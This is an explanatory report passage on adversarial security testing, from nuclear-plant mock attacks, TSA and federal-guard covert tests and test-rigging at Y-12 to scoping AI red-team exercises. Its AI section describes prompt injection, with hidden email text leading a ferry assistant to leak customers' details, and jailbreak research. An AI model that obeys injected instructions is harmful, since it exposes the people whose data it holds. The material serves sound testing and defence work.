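Skilled testers should therefore generally search for the best method rather than repeat methods at random. They should look at the defence first, choose the attack that seems most likely to beat it, and change the attack if it fails. Researchers who test AI safeguards call an attack designed with knowledge of the particular defence an *adaptive attack*. The testers learn from each attempt, so the attempts aren't independent and the formula no longer applies. The report should then describe who the testers were, how long they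 searched and what they knew.

### Is it a mistake to fix the attacker in advance?

A written description of a threat goes out of date. When the NRC proposed new security rules in June 2026, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the existing ones had "reflected the threats and technologies of the past". The design basis threat, which the proposal keeps, lists land and water vehicles but no aircraft or drones. Revisions can also be slow. The NRC proposed the previous rewrite in November 2005 and finished it in March 2007. Labels on safes have the same problem, because they stay the same even though burglars can buy better saws every year.

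But a test without a written threat still assumes some kind of attacker, and that assumption may be just as outdated. If the threat is written down, someone can at least notice that it doesn't mention drones. Owners can also guard against a growing threat by continuing a test after the defence has passed it. If the depot keeps out two people with hand tools, the testers can come back with power tools, and then with a copied key, until they get in. The board would then know how much stronger an attacker has to be before the defence fails.

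Cost and danger are more serious difficulties, especially for nuclear plants. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) calls full-scale exercises the most resource-intensive part of a plant's testing programme. It proposes that each guard take part in one every three years instead of every year, and that plants hold two smaller tactical drills a year instead of four. Each plant would still run at least one full exercise a year. The NRC argues that guard forces are now mature enough for this. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) replies that the aim is to save the owners money.

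The same proposal would abolish the minimum of ten armed responders per plant and let each plant work out how many it needs to defeat the design basis threat. Plants could also rely partly on the police, or entirely on them with the commission's approval. This seems reasonable in principle, because ten is unlikely to be right for every reactor. But a plant that wants to manage with six has to show that six are enough, and exercises are some of the best evidence for that. A plant that relies on the police would need to include them in the exercise, since the result may depend mostly on how quickly they arrive. It is therefore odd to relax both the minimum and the drills.

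Owners can often make a test much cheaper and safer by dividing the attack into parts. A laboratory can test a sample of the door with a saw, testers can try to get past the receptionist, and the guards can practise their response on another day. The consultant then combines the results with a calculation like the one for the depot. This approach can miss failures that happen only when several things go wrong at once, such as a guard leaving his post to help with a fire alarm that the intruders set off.

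Testers who copy a known group may miss whatever the group does next. They may even make the defence worse if the defenders learn to recognise Carbanak's old emails and pay less attention to anything else. EU rules partly address this by letting banks include one scenario that departs from known threats. Another solution is to fix the attacker's resources and leave the method open. The board might specify two people, six weeks, £10,000 and no inside help. The results are harder to compare with last year's, because the testers may use different methods, but they are a better guide to what a thinking opponent would do. An organisation that can afford both could use the known group's methods as a minimum and then let the testers improvise.

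A successful attack shows that a route exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it. A tester might get into a depot through a drain that no burglar would consider. Even so, one success is enough to refute an owner's claim that nobody could reach the safe, and it may justify repairs where a break-in would be disastrous.

Owners who have to choose between repairs need more information, such as what the route cost, which skills and knowledge it needed, and whether it works a second time. On the figures for the 200 depots, a second independent success by the capable tester would raise the chance that a depot is weak from 90% to about 99%. The more a repair costs, the more of this is worth finding out. The board can replace a faulty alarm switch on the outer door without estimating how many burglars would choose that door, but it should probably make the estimate before moving the depot to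 another town.

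## What have covert tests and exercises found, and when did they mislead?

Companies seldom publish the results of tests on their own buildings, so most of the public record comes from government agencies, especially in the United States. That record probably makes defences look worse than they are, because tests in which the guards caught everyone rarely make the news.

### Airport checkpoints

Before September 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration, which then regulated airport security in the United States, had a red team that tried to carry weapons and dummy bombs past screeners. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of its leaders, later said that the team had usually succeeded, and that managers had told it not to write up some findings or retest airports that had done badly. The US Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, announced in 2003 that an investigation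 had supported his charge of mismanagement.

The FAA might not have prevented the hijackings even if it had listened to its red team. The rules at the time allowed passengers to carry short knives, so a screener who followed the rules perfectly might still have let the hijackers through. The red team had tested whether screeners found forbidden weapons, and the hijackers may not have needed any.

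The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over airport checkpoints after the September 11 attacks. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from its parent department, Homeland Security, had sneaked fake weapons and explosives past its screeners in 67 of 70 tests. The figure came from officials briefed on a report by the department's inspector general. One tester set off a metal detector, and the screener who then patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

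Seventy attempts are enough to show that the screeners did badly against these testers. If the attempts were independent, catching 3 out of 70 is compatible with a true detection rate between about 1% and 12% (95% confidence interval). It is harder to tell how closely the testers resembled real attackers. Homeland Security officials played down the result by implying that the testers were trained to beat security. The inspector general, John Roth, told senators that they were ordinary auditors from his office, according to The Washington Times (2015). If he was right, the result is worse for the TSA, because a terrorist group could presumably find people at least as capable as auditors.

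Outsiders can't settle the question because, as Roth told the Senate, the department classified the test results as Secret. He later described to the press, in general terms, a round of tests at eight airports, which may have produced the leaked figure. He said his investigators "found layers of security simply missing", and The Washington Times reported that they blamed the technology, the screeners and the TSA's own procedures.

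The leak led to the removal of the TSA's acting director. Roth (2015) told a House committee that the secretary of homeland security had summoned the agency's leaders within 24 hours of receiving the preliminary results and ordered an immediate plan to fix the problems. Changes to training, operations and policy followed, though Roth couldn't describe most of them in public.

However, the TSA had apparently known about the problem already. Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* quotes Roth as saying that the failures did not surprise the agency, whose internal tests had shown similar results. The agency's leaders may have been quietly working on fixes, but they seem to have moved much faster once an outsider had run the test and the press had the results.

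A later round of covert tests, after David Pekoske became head of the TSA, led to eight recommendations. International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* quotes a member of Congress who found the briefing disturbing and reminded colleagues that it had to remain classified. The public therefore can't tell whether screeners had improved since the earlier tests, only that they did badly again.

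### Guards at federal buildings

More figures are public for federal buildings. The Federal Protective Service (FPS), another part of Homeland Security, pays private companies for about 13,000 guards, who screen visitors at roughly 2,500 buildings. In 2009, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, carried bomb components into federal buildings without any guard noticing. *Federal Protective Service* (2025) describes a newer series of GAO's own tests and analyses the tests that FPS runs on its guards.

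| Tests | What the testers carried | How often guards found it |
|---|---|---|
| FPS, from July 2009 | Prohibited items such as guns and knives | 18 of 53 tests (34%) |
| FPS, fiscal years 2020 to 2023 | Prohibited items, from a standard kit since 2022 | About half of 488 tests |
| GAO, published in 2025 | A baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife, in a bag | 14 of 27 tests (52%) |

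In 2009, the guards found about a third of the test items. They may have improved since then, but the regions didn't all use the same test kit until 2022, so the later testers may have carried items that were easier to spot.

GAO's own 27 tests give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If they are treated as independent trials, 14 successes are compatible with a true rate from about 32% to 71%. GAO also didn't choose the 14 buildings at random. It selected offices that the public visits, in different regions and with different guard companies, and it classed eleven of them as high-risk. It therefore warns that the result doesn't generalise to other buildings. FPS's much larger set of tests gives a similar rate, which makes it less likely that GAO happened to pick unusually bad buildings.

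The tests also cover only one kind of intruder, a visitor with a small weapon in a bag. Since guards can search every bag, a guard who missed the baton would probably also have missed something better hidden. But some attackers don't hide their weapons, and a test with pepper spray doesn't measure how guards would handle a gunman. GAO credits the guards with stopping a shooting at a federal building in Dallas in 2019.

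Guards also found more than 750,000 prohibited items in the four years to 2023, but that count doesn't show how many they missed. If they missed half of what ordinary visitors brought, as they did in the covert tests, another 750,000 items got in. Most of these items probably belonged to people who had forgotten what was in their bags, since carrying pepper spray or a pocketknife is often legal in the street outside.

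FPS had trouble learning from its tests because of how it recorded them. GAO had to discard 41 of the 529 tests in FPS's database, some because the written description contradicted the recorded result and others because it was unclear whether a test had taken place. Staff had recorded similar outcomes as a pass in one case and a fail in another. In more than 80% of the cases GAO reviewed, the reason given for failure was "human factor", but some of the descriptions pointed to specific problems that managers could address with repairs or training, such as faulty equipment or a guard who found the item and didn't tell anyone.

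GAO recommended that FPS collect better data on its tests, analyse the data and use the results to improve detection, and Homeland Security agreed. In September 2025 the House of Representatives voted 402 to 0 for a bill that would require FPS to standardise these data and guard companies to retrain any guard who fails a test, Government Executive (2025) reported.

### Mock battles at nuclear plants

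In the NRC's force-on-force exercises at nuclear plants, the guards know when the attack will come, so the exercises aren't covert. They test whether the guards can defeat the design basis threat. An exercise takes several weeks, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* and an NRC background paper.

Inspectors begin by touring the plant, noting where the guards take up positions, and playing through attacks on a model of the site. They then plan attacks on the plant's weak points, with advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command. The goal of each attack is a *target set*, the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or drain the pool that holds spent fuel.

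The mock attackers spend about two weeks turning this into a detailed plan and rehearsing it. Meanwhile, the plant writes instructions for the *controllers*, the referees who follow both sides and rule on events that nobody can stage, such as an explosion. The plant can also challenge parts of the attack that it considers unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat. On the day, both sides fire blanks, and their weapons send out laser pulses that sensors on the other side's clothing register as hits. A second shift of guards with real ammunition protects the plant during the exercise.

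In 2025 the NRC ran 33 of these exercises, nearly all at power plants and the rest at a factory that makes nuclear fuel. It rated 30 effective, meaning the guards protected the target set. It rated one marginal, because the attackers destroyed part of the set before the guards stopped them, and two ineffective. Three more exercises were cancelled because of bad weather and a gap in government funding.

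The NRC counted eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, with no more than two in any year. In an ineffective exercise at a reactor, the mock attackers "destroy" everything in the target set, which in a real attack would probably melt fuel. Yet the NRC gave all eight its mildest rating, for findings of "very low" security significance. The two from 2025 are among the 57 findings with that rating at power plants that year, so someone who read only the totals would probably not realise that mock attackers had reached their goal twice.

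Lyman (2026) reports in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that by 1998 mock attackers had beaten the guards at 27 of the 57 plants tested, even though the owners had strengthened their security in advance. Lyman is a long-standing critic of the NRC, but he also reports that it raised its standards after the attacks of 2001 and that plants became somewhat better prepared for a while. The drop from 47% of plants to 2 exercises in 33 therefore probably reflects some real improvement.

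It is hard to say how much, because the exercises have changed too. The NRC relaunched them in a new form in 2004. The nuclear industry now manages the mock attackers. Its trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, manages one team, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra manage another. NRC inspectors and military advisers oversee both teams and watch for conflicts of interest, but they can't easily tell whether the attackers are trying their hardest.

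The exercises still reveal problems that a document inspection would miss. For example, inspectors have seen guards move in ways that risked getting them shot by their colleagues. The NRC's staff acknowledge that plants continue to lose exercises despite many earlier inspections.

In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff proposed to drop the words "effective" and "ineffective" and to stop treating a lost exercise as a violation in itself. They argued that the labels had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over the scenarios, and that simulations and time-outs can distort the outcome. They have a point, since a plant that fears a bad mark will argue about the test instead of fixing its security. But the annual report to Congress would no longer give formal outcomes, and outsiders would lose the only series of figures that could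 show whether plants were getting worse.

The staff also proposed letting plants write the detailed scenarios, subject to the NRC's approval. They said a drawback was that this "may create a perception" of less direct oversight. That perception would be accurate, because plants would be helping to design their own tests. In a public summary of the changes, the NRC emphasises that it keeps the authority to review and approve the scenarios.

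Another plan would limit how many features of the design basis threat the attackers can use at once, according to a scoring method the industry is developing. The staff want attacks to stay "reasonable for a private security force to defend against". This reverses the usual order, in which the threat determines how strong the guards must be. A limit could still make exercises more realistic if earlier scenarios combined tactics that no real group would use together.

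In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners approved the new way of describing outcomes and the larger role for plants. The NRC protects its own exercises from conflicts of interest by using independent attackers, supplying standard laser equipment and writing the scenarios. None of these safeguards applies when it observes a plant's own exercise, so it will have to find others before the plants take over the exercises.

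### The guards who saw the test

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. A mock attack there cost $50,000 to $85,000 in the early 2000s, so the site mostly relied on computer simulations and staged a few attacks to check them. On 26 June 2003 it staged four. The simulations had predicted that the guards would clearly lose two of them, but the guards won all four.

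The site's manager became suspicious and asked for an inquiry. *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), by the Energy Department's Office of Inspector General, found that two participating guards had been allowed to watch the simulations of all four attacks the day before. The two men denied that this had affected what they did or told others. The inspectors concluded that the results were "tainted" and that nobody should rely on them.

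They couldn't show that the guards would otherwise have lost, because the simulations that predicted a loss might have been wrong. The test was meant to find that out, but it no longer could. The site might not have discovered the problem if the guards had been expected to win. An organisation that writes down its prediction before a test is more likely to notice a result that is too good.

The inspectors then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described a pattern going back to the mid-1980s. Managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, and whether there would be a diversion. Guards had parked trucks beforehand to serve as cover. The best-prepared people had replaced colleagues scheduled to take part, and six or seven extra armed guards had waited nearby. Some guards had put the batteries in their laser gear backwards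 or smeared the sensors with mud or Vaseline so that they couldn't be "killed".

The inspectors found this testimony credible, but no documents supported it. Two employees of the security contractor, Wackenhut, denied passing on secrets. They said the company trained guards to defend the most vulnerable places, which the tests also attacked, so a guard might mistakenly think someone had leaked the plan. This could explain some of the stories, but not the one about Vaseline. Wackenhut also helped to plan the tests its own guards took part in, and the inspectors told the department to reconsider whether one company should do both.

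On 28 July 2012 three real intruders, an 82-year-old nun and two other antiwar activists (Liang, 2012, *Security Snafu*), broke into Y-12. They cut through three fences, reached the building that holds highly enriched uranium, defaced it and beat on its wall with a hammer. The site was spending about $150 million on security that year.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes how guards responded when the alarms went off. One silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another pointed a camera at the fence but didn't notice the intruders on his screen. A fixed camera covering the spot had been broken for about six months. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to drive up didn't see the intruders until they walked over to his vehicle to surrender.

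Two months earlier, an assessment had concluded that Y-12's systems gave a high probability of detecting intruders. The inspectors didn't dispute this, but pointed out that it covered only the alarm system. In the depot calculation, the chance of detection includes the chance that the person on duty believes the alarm. At Y-12 that chance was evidently low, and a senior official suggested that false alarms and broken equipment had made the guards complacent.

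Honest results in 2003 might not have prevented the intrusion, which came nine years later at a building finished in 2008. The 2003 mock battles tested whether guards could win a gunfight they knew was coming. Even a fair one wouldn't have shown, as the intrusion did, whether anyone would take an alarm seriously in the early hours of a Saturday. Y-12 needed a no-notice test for that. The intrusion also didn't show that thieves could have taken the uranium, because the activists never entered the building.

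The department ordered a full inspection of the guards a month later. On the night of 29 August, the day before the guards were due to take a written knowledge test, an inspector's team found a copy of the test in a patrol vehicle (DOE Office of Inspector General, *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials*, 2012). According to Huotari's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating, but questions testimony* (2012), investigators found no evidence that the security company had tried to cheat, but doubted the credibility of the contractors who denied it.

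### Millennium Challenge 2002

The US Joint Forces Command held a war game called Millennium Challenge over three weeks in the summer of 2002. The people in charge changed the rules openly, whereas the defenders at Y-12 allegedly bent theirs in secret. The game combined computer simulation with exercises by real troops, and it set a future American force, the blue side, against a hostile state in the Persian Gulf, the red side.

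Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red side. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger so that the blue side couldn't intercept them, then struck first with missiles and small boats and sank much of the American fleet in the simulation. The controllers brought the ships back and continued. Later they told him to expose his air defences so that the blue side could destroy them, and forbade him to fire on aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper gave up his command partway through and complained that the game had become scripted.

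The organisers denied rigging the exercise. They argued that Millennium Challenge was an experiment in new ways of fighting, many of which came into play only after the fleet had arrived. Thousands of real soldiers were waiting to rehearse a landing, and they would have had little to do for the rest of the exercise if the fleet had stayed sunk.

This is a good reason for bringing back the ships. Bringing them back resembles the leg-ups that banks give to stuck testers, except that it helped the defenders. As with a leg-up, the record still has to show the first result, which was that the red side sank the fleet. The later restrictions are harder to defend. A landing that the enemy may not shoot at can show whether the troops arrive in the right order, but not whether the plan would work in a war. The command's own report on the exercise later acknowledged that the controllers had constrained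 the red side so much that the outcome was scripted. Even so, some officials spoke of the new concepts as if the game had validated them.

### Does testing make break-ins rarer?

Agencies publish how often defenders fail tests, which isn't the same as how often real intruders get in. To find out whether testing reduces break-ins, an agency would have to compare sites it tests with similar sites it doesn't. Serious break-ins are so rare that the comparison would take a long time.

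Suppose that intruders seriously breach ten of the 2,500 guarded federal buildings in a normal year, and that regular testing would halve the rate. If FPS tested a random half of the buildings, it could expect five breaches a year in the untested half and two or three in the tested half. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 68 breaches in all, which would take nine years. By then the guards, the weapons and probably the buildings' tenants would have changed.

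Before-and-after comparisons are quicker but easy to misread. Nuclear plants lose fewer exercises than they did in the 1990s, but the NRC changed the security it required and the exercises themselves over the same period. Federal guards still missed about half of the test items after more than a decade of testing. This suggests that testing achieves little if nobody acts on the results, though the guards might have become worse without the tests.

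Secrecy makes it harder to tell when a covert test has misled. Agencies have good reason to hide how a tester got a dummy bomb past a scanner, since a terrorist could copy the method. They have less reason to hide the overall success rate. Revealing that screeners miss most dummy bombs may encourage terrorists, but it also puts pressure on the agency to fix the checkpoint, as it did with the TSA in 2015. GAO gives officials a full report and then publishes a version without the sensitive details.

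An agency can more easily find out whether a particular fix works. FPS could give new training to the guards at a random half of its buildings, then send testers with the same items to both halves without telling them which guards had been trained. If the training raised detection from 50% to 65%, about 340 tests in total would give an 80% chance of noticing the difference. FPS already runs about 130 tests a year, so it could have an answer in under three years if its staff record a pass the same way every time.

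## How is an attack on an AI system scoped?

Suppose a ferry company puts a customer service assistant on its website. The assistant runs on a *language model*, a program that writes replies to text, which the company rents from an AI developer. The company has added instructions that customers don't see and a filter that blocks dangerous or abusive messages to and from the assistant. It has also given the assistant tools for looking up bookings, issuing refunds of up to £200, and reading and answering the company's email. The company hires an AI red team to find out whether someone could make the assistant do harm.

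Like the county records office before its break-in, the ferry company has to settle matters such as the target, the permitted methods and who hears about the findings. Some of these are harder to specify for an AI system. The records office could ask the testers to photograph a red card it had put on a shelf, but the ferry company has to describe in advance what counts as a harmful reply, and such a reply can be worded in many ways.

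### The model or the whole product?

Testers can attack either the model alone, through the developer's own interface, or the product that customers use, which includes a filter, tools and hidden instructions.

| Flaw | Test of the model alone | Test of the whole product |
|---|---|---|
| With some coaxing, the model explains how to smuggle fireworks onto a ship | Finds it | Misses it, because the filter blocks the reply |
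| The model obeys instructions hidden in text that it should only summarise | Finds it, but sees nothing worse than an odd reply | Finds that an email with hidden text makes the assistant send a stranger the details of other customers |
| The booking tool asks for a booking number but no surname | Misses it | Finds that anyone can read other people's bookings by guessing numbers |
| The refund limit applies to each request instead of each booking | Misses it | Finds that a customer can get £600 by asking three times |

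The email attack is a *prompt injection*, which places instructions in text that a model reads as part of a task. If a model follows these instructions, that has little practical consequence until someone connects the model to an email account. The faults in the booking and refund tools are ordinary software faults, and a tester who knew nothing about AI could have found them.

If the ferry company tests only the model, it will learn about the model's answers on fireworks but nothing about its own bookings. Testing the whole product also leaves a gap, because the model can still give the fireworks answer behind the product's filter, and attackers who study a filter can often get round it. Another firm may also rent the same model and use it without a filter. The developer sells to many firms, so it needs a test of the model, while the ferry company mainly needs a test of the product.

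Testing an AI system's parts separately can't replace testing the whole system, or vice versa. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that parts that are safe on their own can combine into a vulnerable system, and that a secure system can contain insecure parts if the right controls surround them.

### Attacker, access and budget

The company also has to choose which attacker the testers will imitate. It could be a stranger in the chat window, a fraudster who sends emails with hidden instructions, or an employee who can edit the pages that the assistant consults. Harm can also occur without an attacker, and testers who imitate only fraudsters will miss it. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, includes the example of a chatbot that gives false legal advice to someone who means no harm. At the ferry company,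 this might be a passenger who asks whether she can claim for a late sailing, believes the wrong answer and misses the deadline.

The choice of attacker matters more for an AI system than for the depot with the exam papers. CSET notes that the threat model determines both which tests are allowed and what counts as harm. For example, an assistant that reads out a booking to the person who made it is working as intended, but it breaches her privacy if it reads the same booking to her former husband.

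*Access* can range from the chat window alone to the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. By Kerckhoffs's principle, the company should show the testers its hidden instructions, because customers can often get an assistant to reveal them. The company might also switch the filter off for part of the test. This would be a leg-up like those that banks give their testers, so the report has to mention it.

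Some developers publish their model's weights, so anyone can download and change the model. Attackers then have complete access, and Sinha and colleagues note that the developer can't repair the model after release. A test through a chat window would badly underestimate what such attackers can do.

Budgets vary widely. Feffer, Qian and colleagues found in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) that AI red-teaming participants have had between thirty minutes and two weeks. Participants in one study received $38 each, while security professionals in another received $2,000 for ten hours. Automated attacks usually have a limit on messages instead of hours, and one widely used method stops after 20 attempts. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* lists commercial prices of $25,000 for basic automated testing and up to $200,000 for an assessment of the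 full system.

The budget should allow for repeated attempts, because a model may refuse a request once and grant an identical one later. The team also needs to record which version of the model it attacked, because the developer could replace it during the test and the ferry company might not notice.

### Success, limits and disclosure

If the assistant writes "I have refunded £500" and no money moves, a tester could count the attack as a success or a failure. The company should decide beforehand what counts as success. For the refund tool, it could require that money arrives in a test account, which leaves little to argue about. Deciding whether a reply is insulting or misleading requires judgment, and a test may produce thousands of replies.

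Many teams use another AI model as the judge. CSET's survey of 23 red-teaming tools and related aids found that over half of those that could run tests had AI scorers, and it found none that explicitly provided for human scoring. The documentation didn't discuss how reliable the scores were. An *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the goal, therefore depends on the judge as well as on the model being tested. The ferry company can at least have two people mark a random hundred replies and see how often they agree with the software.

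A high success rate can also be unimportant. Sinha and colleagues cite the criticism that researchers studying *jailbreaks* (attacks that make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse) often compete for small gains in the success rate without asking whether an attacker could have found the same material with a web search.

The rules must then set out what testers may not do, even though their job is to provoke bad behaviour from the system. The ferry company can create dummy bookings, a test bank card and test email addresses, so that a successful attack harms no customer. It should also forbid testers from generating some content at all, such as sexual images of children. Making these is a crime in many countries, and a tester can't assume that a good motive is a defence.

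Gray Swan, an AI security firm, set sensible limits on dangerous actions in instructions that Feffer and colleagues reproduce. It barred testers from deleting data or taking down a service, but required them to document that they could have done so. If an action seemed more likely to cause harm than to provide value, they had to stop and ask. An AI agent running a test might not follow such rules, so the company should also block the forbidden actions in software.

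Testers also need protection, because they may spend days reading about murder, abuse and self-harm. Feffer and colleagues encountered all three when they checked results by hand, even though software had written the attacks. Sinha and colleagues compare the risk to the one social media moderators face, and recommend limiting exposure and offering help afterwards. A company can also let testers decline a topic without giving a reason.

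Finally, the parties agree who will be told about the flaws. The ferry company's programmers can repair the booking tool themselves, but the model's developer needs to know about the hidden instructions in emails, because every firm that rents the model may have the same problem. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which news of a flaw didn't spread. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

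Majumdar and colleagues want coordination centres for AI that would pass such reports on. Each report would carry tags, such as a model's name, and firms that build on that model could subscribe to its tag. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes current efforts to catalogue AI flaws and incidents as "emerging" but "fragmented", with one database for harms reported in the press and another for flaws that users submit.

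### Should AI testers copy cybersecurity?

Sinha and colleagues think that AI red teams have neglected most of this. They use an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on the older practice of red-teaming in computer security to compare the stages of an exercise that each group describes. None of the AI papers reports a *pre-engagement* stage, when testers and client agree on the goals and rules. None reports scanning for weaknesses, analysing them, or attacking the ordinary software around the model. The computer-security papers cover more stages, but none describes a team that exploited an AI component.

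Part of the gap may come from comparing different kinds of work. A researcher who downloads a model and attacks it on her own computer has no client to negotiate with, and commercial testers rarely publish their contracts. The count therefore covers only what papers report, which may differ from what hired teams do. Even so, readers need to know the rules of a test to interpret its result.

As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues propose formal rules of engagement for clients and testers. The client defines the scope, the attackers it worries about and the outputs it wants. It also gives testers reasonable legal protection and lets them publish after a grace period. The testers stay within the limits and report flaws in the agreed way. The threat model should rest on evidence about real attackers, and the team should update it as those attackers change. For the ferry company, this probably means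 testing more for refund fraud than for fireworks.

Other researchers want AI to have its own institutions, including separate disclosure centres and *bug bounties* (rewards for outsiders who report flaws). They argue that AI differs in kind from other software, and that borrowed rules would impose the wrong structure while the field is changing fast. They have a point about repairs, because many flaws in AI models have no known fix. Researchers have spent over a decade studying images that fool image-recognition systems, with little progress. A programmer can often fix a flaw in other software with a small change to the code, so researchers keep it secret until the fix is ready, but it would be odd to do the same for a flaw that may never be fixed.

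Sinha and colleagues reply that computer security already has to manage flaws like this. Spectre, a family of processor weaknesses, has no general fix, so manufacturers block particular attacks and add further layers of defence. The researchers also argue that attackers take the easiest route, whether the weakness is in the AI or in the software.

This argument is convincing for the ferry company's bookings and emails, but less so in the case of the passenger who missed her deadline, because nobody attacked anything. A security team that receives her complaint may not recognise the problem as a flaw. Sinha and colleagues would bring in outside experts, such as psychologists, when a test covers harms of this kind. A single address for reports, with different specialists to handle them, would answer most of the objection without a second set of institutions.

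A red team in a building can stop once it has found one way in. AI red-teamers, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), mainly try to cover the whole "harm surface", meaning everything that could go wrong with a model or system. This is closer to a penetration test, or even a vulnerability scan, than to the exercises that armies and banks run. It also makes the list of harms the most important part of the scope, because testers will rarely find harms that aren't on it.

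Majumdar and colleagues would add a great deal to the list. They argue that current exercises concentrate on flaws in models and overlook how people, organisations and other software interact with them. They propose red-teaming an AI system at seven stages, from the first idea to its retirement. At the first stage, the ferry company's red team would ask whether the company needs an AI assistant for refunds, when a web form might do. This resembles the broad kind of red-teaming in which people criticise a plan. It could stop the company from building something foolish, but it is hard to say when such an exercise is complete or what would count as failing it.

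Majumdar and colleagues want AI testers to learn from computer security, but they concede that its methods may not transfer, because AI systems behave probabilistically and their effects depend heavily on the people around them.

### How much do the testers' instructions matter?

The instructions given to testers are often much shorter than a set of rules of engagement. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on software, and found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. Some told testers to make the AI "behave badly", while others named one risk and divided it into categories. The shortest were a single line and the longest ran to more than 500 words. Other dimensions included the expertise required, the time allowed, the pay and the forbidden actions, so two tests of the same system for the same harm could be very different.

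To test whether this affects results, they ran an experiment in which software played the testers. They took real instructions from five organisations: Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. A language model rewrote each for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, and harm to a person's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the broadest level named only that category, the middle level named loss of life, and the narrowest added step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin.

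The same model then wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them automatically. Feffer and colleagues ran them all against five target models, making 22,500 attacks in total. Some responses failed for technical reasons, which left 20,812. Another AI model marked each reply out of ten, and a mark of six or more counted as a success.

| Property of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
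| Broad risk | 18.3% |
| Narrower risk | 16.1% |
| Narrower risk with one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

The effect of specificity varied by type of harm, which the averages don't show. For harm to autonomy, success fell from 19.2% with the broadest instructions to 15.3% with the narrowest, and for physical harm from 14.6% to 12.5%. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. On one target, GLM-5.2, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only 5.3% when they named something like ricin. The developers had presumably trained it to refuse such requests, and the broad instructions led to attacks that were less obviously dangerous.

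Instruction length was the strongest predictor in the statistical analysis. Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use its existing knowledge and long ones give it plenty of material, while medium ones restrict it without helping much. Short instructions did better than long ones after the researchers adjusted for the kind of harm, the source of the instructions and the target.

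These effects are mostly modest. Together, the measured properties of the instructions explained about 6% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded. Adding the kind of harm, the source and the target model raised this to about 10%. A typical change of target model multiplied the odds of success by about 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied them by about 1.24. Someone comparing two published success rates could therefore easily mistake a difference in what the models were asked for a difference between the models.

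The evidence for the result on examples is weak, though it looks like the most useful result. Feffer and colleagues assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail themselves, but the examples and definitions came with the original instructions. Only Anthropic's and AISI's instructions included examples, and only Meta's and AISI's defined the harm. For both examples and definitions, the 20,812 attacks therefore compare only two organisations' instructions with those of three others.

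AISI's instructions belong to both groups, so the gap between the two averages must come from Anthropic's and Meta's. The gap implies that attacks based on Anthropic's instructions succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than those based on Meta's. Anthropic gave testers examples but also encouraged them to be creative. Meta told testers to avoid clearly offensive words and to keep each message under about thirty words, which may have limited the attacks more than any definition did.

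People might also respond differently. A human tester can ask what the instructions mean, get bored, or ignore them and follow a hunch. Language models can react even to meaningless changes in formatting, so Feffer and colleagues expected some effect and set out mainly to measure it. They present the simulation as a reason to run studies with people, not as a substitute for them. The main patterns recurred when they used a more advanced commercial model as the attacker, and again when they used it as a target. But a single AI judge scored the main results, which covered only three of many kinds of harm.

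A company can act on the findings without trusting every number, because rewriting a page of instructions takes little work. The ferry company could tell half its testers to make the assistant do something the company would regret, and the other half to obtain another customer's address. It could keep the detailed definitions of harm for the people who mark the replies. The report should include the instructions, or a description of them if the full text would help attackers. Otherwise, if the report lists few psychological harms, readers can't tell whether the assistant rarely produces them or the testers weren't asked to look for them.

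### What officials expect

The European Union has the most detailed official expectations. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote a chapter on safety and security for developers in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to a statement by its chairs reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. According to the European Commission, the chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models, so the ferry company's developer may have to follow it but the ferry company doesn't.

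Developers who sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice agree that both their own staff and "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" will test their models, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The external testing requirement stayed in the code despite discussions about removing it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A developer can claim an exemption by showing that its model is about as safe as one that has already been through external evaluation. This avoids repeated work on near-identical models, but the exemption's effect depends heavily on who decides that two models are alike.

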